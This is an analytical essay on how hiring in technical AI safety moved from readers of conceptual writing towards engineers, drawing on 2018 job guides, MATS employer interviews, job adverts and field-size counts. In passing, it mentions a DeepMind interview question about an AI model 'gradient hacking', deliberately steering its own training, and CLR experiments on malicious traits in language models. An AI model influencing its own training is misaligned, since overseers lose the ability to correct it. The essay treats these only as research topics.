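A single new employee could redirect a good deal of research if he was senior enough. Amodei was new to alignment when he became one of the main people to shape the experimental approach, and he was lead author of a 2016 paper that Ngo counts among its first steps. When Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he persuaded colleagues who had paid little attention to GPT-2 that they were falling behind, and in 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. The engineers who answered Jones's advert in 2021 are much less likely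 to have had this kind of influence, since Anthropic had already decided what it wanted them to build.

Some evidence suggests that incentives affected who stayed. Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague told Ngo that in 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but chose not to write them up and continued with theory. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit thinks writing them up instead would probably have made the group bigger and its members richer and better known. The group's funding has increased since the start of 2026.

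Christiano's career is harder to reconcile with this account. He left OpenAI to do theory at the small Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, did the same. A commenter pointed out that these moves are surprising if prestige and influence had drawn them to OpenAI. Ngo answered that after a few years at such a company a person gains less by staying, so leaving is consistent with his view. He may be right, but then it is hard to say what career would count against his view.

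A proper test would follow many organisations over time. For each year *t*, let *S* be the share of an organisation's technical staff who had run machine-learning experiments before they joined, and *E* the share of its current projects that are experimental. One could then estimate two equations:

```
E(t+1) = a + b·E(t) + c·S(t)
S(t+1) = d + e·S(t) + f·E(t)
```

If recruits changed the research, *c* should be positive, because a more experimental staff this year would mean more experimental projects next year, and if the research changed the hiring, *f* should be positive. Both could be positive, which would mean that each change reinforced the other. The estimates would also have to allow for shocks that hit every organisation at once, such as the release of ChatGPT, since these could raise both shares.

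Staff pages and CVs would supply most of *S*. Published papers can appear a year or more after the work begins, so using them to measure *E* would make the research seem to change later than it did, which would favour the recruitment view. Grant applications would be better because they give the date, the people and the planned work. Funders could also use them to check the story of Alice and Bob, by comparing how often they renewed grants for theory and for experiments when the applicants had looked equally strong at the start.

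## Whether demand for engineers came before GPT-3

The demand for engineers came before GPT-3. Eighteen months before the model's release, six employers doing safety-related work were advertising for engineers. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide by Catherine Olsson and staff at the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, lists the vacancies. Olsson was then an engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

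| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems for machine-learning researchers |
| November 2016 | Paul Christiano argues for work on "prosaic" AI |
| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train a simulated robot on human preferences |
| 2017 | MIRI starts research that needs programmers |
| May 2018 | The first research engineer joins OpenAI's safety team |
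| November 2018 | Olsson's guide appears |
| May 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| November 2021 | Andy Jones appeals for engineers at Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Jones's appeal came a year before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT and the public concern that followed it can't have started the change in hiring. The 2018 vacancies also fit Ngo's date for the turn to experiments, around 2015, better than Krueger's date of 2020, though Krueger was describing interest among AI researchers in general.

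### The vacancies of 2018

Three of the employers had posts open to software engineers with no machine learning experience. OpenAI's safety team wanted someone to build interfaces that let people help train AI, and to collect data for larger language models. MIRI wanted software engineers. Ought, a small research group, preferred people excited by functional programming and compilers. It was testing whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, with each person thinking for only a short time.

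The other jobs required experience implementing machine-learning algorithms. OpenAI wanted engineers for alignment and interpretability. DeepMind was hiring for its Technical AGI Safety team and for a second team that worked on robustness and verification, which means proving that a neural network stays within set limits. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley offered one- to two-year jobs to engineers who could test alignment ideas on learning systems. Google had no AI safety team, but some of its researchers worked on related problems such as learning from human feedback.

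According to Olsson, applicants needed a technical degree or comparable experience, enough skill to pass a Google programming interview, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco area. The only safety requirement was an "interest in working on AI safety". Those who had never implemented a machine-learning algorithm could expect to practice for at least 200 hours. Olsson told them not to worry about safety or reading all the latest papers during that stage.

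There was demand for engineers before GPT-3, but it was small. In 2018, MIRI counted only three other teams dedicated to technical alignment, at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Berkeley center. OpenAI's safety team had about six people. Buck Shlegeris wrote at the time that MIRI would take dozens of engineers if it could find them, but would probably hire about ten over the next year.

Money may have contributed to the demand for engineers even before GPT-3. An engineer who moved into the field and advised others in late 2018 had noticed a year earlier that funding was becoming less of a problem and engineering expertise more of one. This supports part of the funding explanation, since a group can't be short of engineers until it can afford to pay them. But funding does not explain why OpenAI wanted people who could train neural networks while Ought wanted people who liked compilers.

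### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Olsson's guide accompanied *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, the engineer who had joined OpenAI's safety team that May. Ziegler had started a machine learning doctorate at Stanford with almost no background in the subject and gone on leave after two weeks. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, and he had helped prove that a file system would never lose data.

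In January 2018 Ziegler asked Amodei, who led the safety team, how to prepare for a job there. Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ziegler and a housemate worked on the list full-time for about six weeks. They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, reading each for perhaps an hour and a half and discussing it for half an hour.

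They spent most of their effort rebuilding a handful of the algorithms in working code, which took two to ten days each. They tried each algorithm first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on Atari games. When their version of one algorithm, PPO, scored far below OpenAI's published version, they compared the two programs. Small choices in how OpenAI prepared the game's images mattered more than the bugs they had fixed. They also lost a week because a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, was not passing on part of the training signal, so a setting they kept turning up had no effect.

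OpenAI, which had a leading safety team, was already testing this kind of work in interviews two years before GPT-3. Candidates for research engineering posts had to write machine-learning code on the spot. Ziegler passed, though he considered his knowledge "pretty shaky" and said he had been lucky. He also had an offer from MIRI, where a background in formal verification was probably an advantage.

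Ziegler's arrival let Christiano and Geoffrey Irving hand over some of their programming and spend more time on ideas. But Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. A couple of good programmers had done trials with the team but found machine learning too much of a pain, and one of them went to MIRI instead.

Ziegler had heard about AI safety for years through effective altruism, so he was partly the old kind of recruit. Olsson was not that kind of recruit, and had contacted an acquaintance at OpenAI in 2016 while thinking of leaving a doctorate in neuroscience. Pay and prestige attracted her, and she was curious about why some of her friends were worried, but she only became worried herself later. In the interview she warned newcomers about reading lists with 12 books to finish first, and said the ideas in *Superintelligence*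 were far removed from the daily work.

Both of these people succeeded, and 80,000 Hours chose them because it wanted others to follow, so their cases can't show how often such moves worked. They do show that by 2018 a person could join a safety team by proving a practical skill, without an original idea about alignment. Ziegler said he had left Stanford partly because he had no such idea, and he joined OpenAI because he could work on other people's ideas.

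### Deep learning before language models

OpenAI needed Ziegler for a line of experiments that began with a simulated robot, a single hopping leg that researchers wanted to do a backflip. Reinforcement learning normally needs a formula that scores every attempt, and nobody could easily write one for a good backflip. In the 2017 experiment, people instead watched pairs of short clips and picked the better attempt. After a few hundred comparisons, the system had learned enough about their preferences to train the leg. The experiment was a real test of an alignment method on a very simple system, although Jones wrote in 2021 that researchers could only make predictions before GPT-3.

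Christiano, who worked on that experiment, had argued in a November 2016 essay that researchers should start working immediately on aligning "prosaic" AI. He put the chance that people would build such AI at more than 10%.

Christiano argued that not knowing which design would win reduced the value of early research only by a limited factor. If the most likely design has probability *p* of being the right one, a researcher who works on it today does useful work with probability *p*, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is one in four, waiting makes the work at most four times as productive. Christiano also thought that the most important details were large design choices, and that there were few of these to choose between.

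Some MIRI researchers thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, and that strong evidence of impossibility would still be useful because it would give AI developers a reason to slow down or change their approach.

The argument did not immediately create jobs for engineers. In the same essay, Christiano admitted that no alignment proposal was "shovel-ready". Nobody knew how to write the code, and researchers needed better ideas before they would know which experiments to run. By late 2018, the engineer who was advising newcomers said that OpenAI's safety team apparently believed it had many "shovel-ready" ideas to hand to engineers. The team had reached that point in two years through work on the hopping leg, before GPT-3 existed.

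Part of OpenAI's demand for engineers before GPT-3 did come from language models, though much weaker ones. By the autumn of 2018, its safety team was trying to apply human feedback to systems that used ordinary language. About four people worked on this, more than on a typical project there, and Ziegler thought that language models were "starting to get surprisingly good". But Ziegler had prepared mainly on reinforcement learning, and the machine-learning jobs elsewhere involved other kinds of learning systems, so deep learning in general explains these vacancies better than language models do.

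### MIRI's programmers

Deep learning does not explain MIRI's vacancies, because in 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors. It wanted a new way to build powerful AI that people could understand and direct from the start. MIRI thought that an advanced AI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its reliability.

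As part of the new research, MIRI's staff built software to test their intuitions. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a functional programming language, and got feedback by seeing whether the code passed the language's consistency checks or whether they had a proof. MIRI looked for people at the level of a very good Google programmer. It did not require a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning.

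Programmers could speed up this research in a way they could not speed up agent foundations. MIRI had also raised more money over the previous year, enough to try new directions alongside the old one. Machine learning had some indirect influence, because its rapid progress alarmed many of the staff and made them feel they had to hurry.

By late 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff and expected a team of 20 by February. But in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and some of the staff were leaving. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, but he thought the work had moved too slowly given how soon very capable AI might arrive. He did not mention GPT-3, which had come out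 seven months earlier.

MIRI's hiring is hard to reconcile with any single-cause explanation. It wanted programmers at about the same time as OpenAI, but for research designed to avoid OpenAI's methods. It also still cared about reading after it started hiring engineers. It wanted people whose research taste was fairly close to its own, and in 2019 it turned Arthur down for knowing too little about AI safety. The rise in demand for engineering and the fall in demand for reading are therefore separate changes, and they may have separate causes.

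### How fast the field grew

Language models have a stronger claim to explain how large the demand became. A count of the field from 2025 covers 70 technical AI safety organisations, 67 of them still active, with about 600 full-time staff at the active ones. On its graphs, growth is slow from 2010 to 2020 and then much faster. That looks like good evidence for GPT-3, but the count has a serious flaw as a test of timing. It calculates the number of staff in year *t* like this:

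```
N(t) = sum of s(i) for every organisation i active in year t
```

Here *s(i)* is the organisation's estimated size in 2025, or its last known size if it has closed. The count therefore uses the same size for an organisation in every year since its founding. It includes all of Google DeepMind's estimated 30 safety staff from 2010, the year DeepMind began, and includes anyone OpenAI's safety teams hired after GPT-3 in the total for 2015.

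This raises the estimates for the early years considerably. The author's earlier count, from 2022, assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, and it gave fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. The new method gives more than 100. Since it exaggerates the early numbers, real growth was probably steeper than the graph shows. The graph's only information about timing comes from founding dates, so it doesn't show when existing organisations hired their staff.

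Even the bend around 2020 may not reflect a change in the growth rate. The author fitted a single curve to the whole period, with staff growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate seems to take off towards the end of a graph with a linear scale. At 21% a year, a field adds more people in the last four of 15 years than in the first 11. Evidence of a real change of pace in 2020 would be a higher growth rate after that year than before it.

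The author estimated the field's size in 2022 and again in 2025, at about 300 and then 600 technical staff. That would be a doubling in three years, but the second count also includes organisations that the first one missed. Neither count separates engineers from mathematicians, so the growth could have come from either group.

The projects themselves give better evidence of scale. Ziegler described safety projects at OpenAI in 2018 as mostly the work of "one researcher or maybe one researcher and a half". Three years later, when some projects ran to millions of lines of code, Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* reported that few people in AI safety had invested in the skills for such work before GPT-3. Both descriptions come from people at companies that trained their own models, and most safety groups worked on a smaller scale. But a company that studies large language models needs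 more engineers for each idea than a team training a simulated leg.

### How much reading employers still expected

80,000 Hours changed its advice in stages, mostly before GPT-3. It published an AI safety syllabus in August 2016 and a review of machine-learning doctorates in June 2017. In March 2018 it interviewed Jan Leike about how to become a machine-learning alignment researcher, and in November Olsson wrote in a guide that engineers needed no more than an undergraduate degree.

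80,000 Hours added a note to the guide in February 2022, saying that the need for software engineers seemed "even greater today" and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. This is the most direct evidence that the reading requirement fell after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT. However, 80,000 Hours cited Jones's appeal as its example of the greater need, so the note does not independently confirm what Jones wrote.

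The formal requirement also could not have fallen much, since Olsson had asked only for an interest in safety. But by 2021 employers had changed where they looked. Olsson wrote the guide for listeners to a podcast about the world's most pressing problems, and suggested that those who could not afford to retrain apply for an effective altruism grant. Many of its readers would already have known the arguments about AI risk. Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, appealed for engineers on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, where most readers probably had not come through the safety community. Jones asked for people who could contribute code to major machine-learning libraries, "as this is what all our research reduces to".

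Ought was recruiting both before and after GPT-3 came out, which allows a comparison within one employer. In 2018 it was running experiments with human participants and looking for engineers who liked compilers. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022), published four weeks before ChatGPT, repeated Jones's argument that developers without deep knowledge of machine learning could help to build and understand large language models. It also added web developers, product managers and designers to the people who could help. Ought had changed its work first and then the people it wanted, which is the order the language-model explanation predicts.

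Later advice from 80,000 Hours still gives some weight to reading about AI safety. *Software engineering* reports a shortage of software engineers in leading AI safety research, and *AI safety researcher career review* says that people who want to do engineering don't need a doctorate. But a fuller review of technical careers, from about 2023, distinguishes between people who carry out experiments and people who lead research. Those who carry out experiments must be very good programmers, and some can get jobs without knowing much about AI safety, though the basics will probably help. Research leads need stronger research taste and a better grasp of theory. The same review found fewer openings in theoretical work, especially for people who were not ready to lead it.

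## Whether employers with different work want different people

If employers hire to suit their work, a company that trains language models and a small group that proves theorems should want different people. The theory group is the more useful test because it often shares funders and colleagues with the experimenters and could easily copy their hiring requirements.

The training programme MATS asked employers this question. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (an online pseudonym), Carson Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The interviews lasted from 30 minutes to two hours, and MATS published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

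The interviewers found that research leaders were the main shortage mostly in middle-sized groups, although they had often heard this said of AI safety as a whole. Even those groups often needed someone who could manage people more than someone with deeper insights.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors start new research directions by linking theory to experiments, and MATS's examples include Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. MATS's main example is Ethan Perez, and it also lists Neel Nanda and Chris Olah. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects. MATS counts its own staff among them.

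These types do not exactly match readers and engineers. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose them from a theory of the problem. Iterators may start out working on whatever they hear is useful, and some develop research taste through practice, as MATS thinks Perez has done. Still, of the three types, the Connector is closest to the recruit MIRI used to look for. MATS considers Connectors nearly impossible to hire from outside, because it thinks people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, in regular argument with others in the field.

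Iterators can come from outside AI safety, though they may need six months or more of extra training. Most have already proved themselves elsewhere, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. Employers also often hire Amplifiers who have had little contact with the field. An employer that mainly wants Iterators and Amplifiers therefore has much less reason to recruit among readers.

| Employer | Wanted most | Also wanted |
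|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at companies that train the largest models | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |
| Academic labs | Iterators | Connectors, more than at companies or small groups |

### Why the rankings differed

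The companies had more experiments than people to run them, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators, who could plan and run a series of experiments without stopping to formalise every intermediate result. Nearly all their jobs also required very good programming skills, because a weaker developer could get lost in the large codebase and because colleagues would later build on the code.

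AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist Engineer* advert makes the same claim about the whole field, that there are more good alignment ideas than people to try them. AE Studio is a consultancy that offers to supply those people, so it has a commercial reason to think so. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, gave a more convincing account in the company's February 2025 hiring notice. He thinks a lot of simple or obvious work would make AI considerably safer, and that the main difficulty is seeing in advance that it will be necessary and then doing it well. He calls such projects "roofshots", as opposed to moonshots, and expects a steady run of them to achieve more than a search for breakthroughs. A team with this strategy needs a few people with foresight and many who can carry out a plan. Shah's team was hiring mostly engineers at first that year and expected a more even split later.

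Small groups had a different reason for wanting Iterators. Most existed because one Connector had an idea and wanted a team to pursue it, so a second Connector would have had little to do except propose another idea. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" guy, said the ideas would have to be really good, since many such people did not have very good ones. Even a famous Connector might not suit a group whose leaders did not believe in that person's ideas.

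One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because Marius Hobbhahn did not become head of Apollo Research through a job advert, and a survey of vacancies would have missed the demand for someone like him. One of the interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

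At around 20 staff, groups began to need Amplifiers because the founders could no longer manage everyone. Several groups would have liked a manager who also had strong research taste, but they found that people with taste and vision tended to be worse at compromise. The job required compromise, and the existing leaders could supply the taste, so these groups looked for people with good social skills and some familiarity with AI safety. MIRI, by contrast, had put research taste first when hiring mathematicians.

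Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small groups did. University researchers see the transformer as one of many designs tried over decades of AI research, so they prize work that connects transformers to older concepts and care less about solving a problem peculiar to transformers for its own sake. Companies and most small safety groups study little besides transformers. This difference is the best support in the interviews for the view that employers' work affects whom they want to hire, because the employers least tied to language models valued people who think about theory more than the others did.

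The answers about independent researchers support the funding explanation instead. Funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted fewer speculative new agendas and more proposals in a few established directions, such as the topics in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals and the projects of MATS's own mentors. MATS inferred that these funders would rather support Iterators. Independent researchers have no employer whose work could determine the requirements, and they can work only on what somebody will pay for.

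### Too many people with ideas

Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become Connectors, but few employers wanted to hire one. Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. MATS concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, who were not ready to refine their ideas or lead a team.

In a discussion of the results, one of the interviewers said that many interviewees had told them something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." On those figures, Connectors would fill only 2% or 3% of the new posts. One good idea can keep many experimenters busy, as with emergent misalignment.

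Part of the problem was that employers could not easily tell which beginners had good ideas. According to MATS, if two candidates have spent the same amount of time in research, the one who has produced many more papers or code contributions of equal quality is the better Iterator. If two candidates get the same score on a programming test, the faster one is better. Several experts usually need to talk to a candidate over weeks to tell whether that person is a promising Connector. A few interviewees thought a test of general intelligence or programming would be enough, but most did not.

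Some of the low demand for Connectors may therefore reflect how hard it is to identify good ones. Language models made it easy for Iterators to demonstrate their skill, but did much less for people whose main strength was their ideas. An employer with hundreds of applications might prefer Iterators for this reason, even if it needed both equally.

MATS responded by deciding to favour Iterators in its own selection and to avoid selecting strongly against Amplifiers. It also decided to treat its programme as a residency for Connectors, without putting too much weight on their short-term output. Since MATS supplies many of the field's new researchers, employers' preferences in 2024 probably affected who they could hire later.

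### How far to trust the interviews

MATS reported a "collective, distilled consensus" without attributing views to anyone, so readers cannot check whether the person describing small groups ran one. It also did not say how many interviewees of each kind there were. If the 31 interviews had been split evenly among the five kinds of employer in the table, there would have been about six for each. The actual average must have been lower because some interviewees were policy experts, so a ranking could depend on two or three people.

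MATS also had an interest in the answer. Its research phase lasted ten weeks, long enough to produce an experimental result but rarely long enough to produce a Connector. It said it favoured Iterators partly because they are comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. But it also had a reason to judge employers' needs correctly, because a programme that misjudged them would soon have trouble placing its graduates.

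A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, disputed the ranking for companies. They said the team considered managers its most important vacancy and had found the post hard to fill. Research engineers were also more important to the team than MATS had suggested, and one of its main papers would have been impossible without them. One of the interviewers answered that a single manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Both could be right, since the rankings do not distinguish how urgently a team needs a type of person from how many it needs. A team may need one manager urgently and still need more Iterators in total.

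The interviews are weak evidence about change over time. MATS held no comparable round before 2024, and its next one was in late 2025, so the answers don't show what the same employers wanted before GPT-3. The interviewees also disagreed about what they would need in future. Most theory groups were left out of the interviews. MATS was mainly interested in work on AI built with current methods and, among theoretical approaches, preferred those with a strong basis in experiments. It thought other theorists had few opportunities.

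### What employers advertise for

Job adverts allow a comparison of named employers, including those that hire theorists. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, may give candidates a coding screen, take-home tests and a trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. In its advert for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR says it judges applicants mainly by work tests. UK AISI's *Careers* page describes one or two skills assessments for technical applicants, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test.

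Redwood Research asks for a deep interest in AI safety and, for technical jobs, experience in machine learning and software. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* listing, as reproduced on a job site, is for a team that looks for emerging dangers and builds tests for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the theory group that Christiano founded. A dash in the table means there is no information on that point.

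| Employer | Test | Machine-learning experience | Knowledge of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | All interviews in Python | Some work on experimental AI projects | "Some familiarity" with technical research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | – | This or another relevant technical field | Knowledge of short- and long-term risks |
| Google DeepMind | Engineering interviews, with AI coding tools allowed | Three years of this or software work | Concern about the risks, but no set reading |
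| UK AI Security Institute | Technical interview or take-home coding test | Hands-on work with language models | Useful but not required |
| Redwood Research | – | Required for technical jobs | "Deep interest" |
| Apollo Research | – | Can come from independent research | – |
| METR | Coding screen and work tests | – | – |
| ARC | Maths and computer science puzzles (2023) | A plus, but not required | – |

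Employers' requirements for machine-learning experience closely match the work. Employers that run experiments on language models want people who have done similar work or can show in a test that they are able to. Redwood Research explains its requirement in its *Member of Technical Staff* advert by noting that staff frequently have to solve software problems such as running many AI agents in parallel, each in its own sealed-off environment.

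Redwood also does conceptual work. Its staff analyse how AI might cause harm and look for countermeasures, using experiments "or otherwise". According to MATS's *Redwood Research* page, Redwood seeks "fast empirical iterators and strategists" for its MATS projects, whose topics include AI futurism. An employer focused on experiments may therefore still have room for someone who mainly contributes arguments, though at Redwood that person will probably also need to code.

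How much employers require applicants to know about AI safety depends much less on the work. OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose daily work is building tests, wants people who already know about the risks. Google DeepMind told applicants in 2025 that it did not expect them to have read "hundreds of blog posts" about alignment, though it says its work depends more on conceptual arguments about future AI than the work of the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI does. Farquhar and Shah (2026) concede in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that this focus has probably made their team late to some opportunities with present systems.

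DeepMind tests conceptual ability directly. Shah gives the example of asking candidates whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", which roughly means deliberately influencing how training changes it. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and candidates may ask what the term means. Interviewers want to see how candidates approach a confusing problem, and Shah says such problems come up all the time in alignment research. MIRI had often relied on workshops and written work to find people with this ability, but DeepMind's interviews can test for it in candidates who have never visited LessWrong.

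Farquhar and Shah strongly encourage candidates to send a paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job. They say an explanation is especially important for anyone whose previous jobs do not show a concern with extreme risks from AI. Reading may still help applicants write this, but a convincing reason for applying matters more than having read particular books.

Catherine Olsson's 2018 guide is the best comparison with the years before 2020, although it summarises vacancies rather than reproducing the adverts. The AI safety requirement it describes is only an interest in the subject, so Anthropic's "some familiarity" and OpenAI's "knowledgeable" are, if anything, slightly stronger requirements. Much of the contrast with the 2010s therefore comes from comparing experimental employers with MIRI.

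### Mathematicians still wanted

ARC works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. It shared an office with Redwood in 2023 and was in daily contact with Redwood's experimenters, but its requirements have remained very different from Redwood's. Most of its successful candidates have a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, applicants for ARC's MATS projects must have the mathematical maturity of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, while basic machine-learning engineering is an "optional extra".

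ARC did change how it viewed applicants' previous thinking about alignment. In early 2022, when it had two researchers, ARC told applicants that they might be an especially good fit if they had thought a lot about alignment, particularly for very powerful AI. It wanted people to invent training methods and then find cases where those methods would fail. Even then, it was open to people with no research background.

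By the summer of 2023, ARC had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It now particularly wanted people who knew those subjects, "regardless of whether they have worked on AI alignment before", and set a three-hour test of puzzles. ARC had begun to put less weight on alignment experience even though it had not turned to experiments. It said this was because its questions had become more precise. A mathematician can start on a well-defined problem without knowing the arguments that led to it, just as an engineer can build a dataset for someone else's experiment.

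ARC does not provide a comparison from before GPT-3. Deep learning has influenced its work, since it studies neural networks. It is also tentatively inviting interest from engineers who would use AI to automate its research, though it has no timetable for hiring them. But it does not require its researchers to have machine-learning experience, as it might if it were copying other employers.

Other theoretical projects recruit in a similar way. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, wants people with a doctorate or equivalent experience in subjects such as mathematics and theoretical physics for its 2026 residency. The topics include interpretability and debate, which many other groups study through experiments, so whom a project recruits depends on its method as well as its subject. The advert *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* is for a theorist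 to work with Yoshua Bengio, with a doctorate and a record of turning subtle intuitions into mathematics.

In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Kosoy required applicants to have proved original, non-trivial theorems. The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme paid for the job, another case of a funder supporting a theorist.

Theory groups naturally hire theorists, so an organisation that changes its work is a harder test of whether the work affects whom an employer wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and much of its earlier research was conceptual. In *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, CLR says it is particularly interested in applicants who want to do experimental AI safety work. Its experiments concern the personas of language models and how malicious traits might arise in them, a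 topic close to research on emergent misalignment. CLR also encourages applications from people who are less familiar with its work but interested in the experiments.

CLR thus linked its expectation of less familiarity from applicants to experiments on language models, as the usual explanation would predict. But it announced both in the same notice, so the notice does not show whether the experiments came before the change in recruitment.

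### When MIRI stopped employing theorists

Demand for theorists can also fall because an employer gives up theory. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its new top priority was public communication and policy change, although it would continue to support some technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

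The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. Its members, including Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI had hired in 2015, planned to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but MIRI (2024) explained that rapid progress in AI had made them doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funding, but decided that it was better to part.

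MIRI stopped employing people to work on agent foundations. It did not replace its mathematicians with machine-learning engineers or decide that mathematicians were the wrong people for the work. But the effect on the field's job market can look the same as if it had. Suppose ten employers each have one technical post, and two of them want a theorist. If one of those two closes its post, the share of posts for theorists falls from 20% to 11%, although the other nine employers have not changed their requirements.

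Language models may still have contributed, because they were a large part of the rapid progress that worried MIRI. This differs from the usual explanation. ARC's theorists could study neural networks, whereas MIRI's leaders saw the models mainly as a sign that time was running out. MIRI had also lost faith in its other main research programme by 2020, partly because progress was slow, so language models were probably not the whole cause.

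The people who lost their jobs could not simply move to an equivalent employer. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and later on job and grant applications. That same year, funders told MATS they wanted more proposals in established directions. The larger grants for theory from UK AISI and Coefficient Giving came afterwards.

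One reader of MIRI's announcement on LessWrong asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support the research that people were supposed to do during the pause. MIRI's answer seems to be mainly about priorities, since it did not say that the research problems had become unimportant.

MIRI has since advertised for people to do its new work. *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* lists projects such as working out how international agreements could cover companies and individuals that control critical AI capabilities. Another project is to identify AI incidents that might shift public opinion and prepare policy responses to them. The work requires an understanding of governments as well as AI, and years spent on logical uncertainty would give an applicant little advantage.

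## Whether readers of conceptual writing were replaced or outnumbered

People who say AI safety used to recruit readers of conceptual writing and now recruits engineers may mean that fewer people enter the field through that writing, that such people are a smaller share of newcomers, or that employers care less whether applicants have read it. Each can be true without the others.

Suppose that in one period 100 people start looking for work in AI safety, 60 of them because of something they read. In the next period 500 people start looking, 100 of them because of something they read. The readers' share has fallen from 60% to 20%, although their number has grown by 40. This is a composition effect, a fall in one group's share that happens only because other groups grew faster.

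Now suppose employers have 50 jobs to fill in the first period and 100 in the second, and they ignore how applicants found the field.

| Invented figures | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for work | 100 | 500 |
| Came through reading | 60 | 100 |
| Readers' share | 60% | 20% |
| Posts | 50 | 100 |
| Readers hired, on average | 30 | 20 |

Employers now hire a third fewer readers, though more readers apply and no employer thinks less of them. A rejected reader could mistake this for a change in employers' taste. Competition for places really has increased. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Showing that employers value reading less would require comparing readers' chances with those of equally skilled applicants who had not done the reading.

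### How many readers there could be

Nobody seems to have counted how many people enter AI safety through reading each year, but the size of the field gives some idea. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including policy and other non-technical staff. With that growth, the number of staff who came in through reading would have fallen only if their share had dropped by almost two-thirds, or by more than half among technical staff alone. The field probably grew more slowly than estimated, so a somewhat smaller drop would have been enough.

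The number of readers in the field has almost certainly grown since 2015. A commenter who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. Even if all 30 had entered the field through essays and books, 5% of the 600 technical staff in 2025 would equal that number, and the true share of readers is probably higher.

Agent foundations is an exception. The same count lists four organisations devoted to it, with 18 staff in total, 10 of them at MIRI. When MIRI's team left in 2024, the number of posts in this kind of research fell, not just their share. But most people who read Yudkowsky or Bostrom never worked on agent foundations, and some of them went on to run experiments.

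### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about what had influenced their careers. Most were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, the effective altruist term for work to improve the long-term future, including AI safety. Rose estimates in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018.

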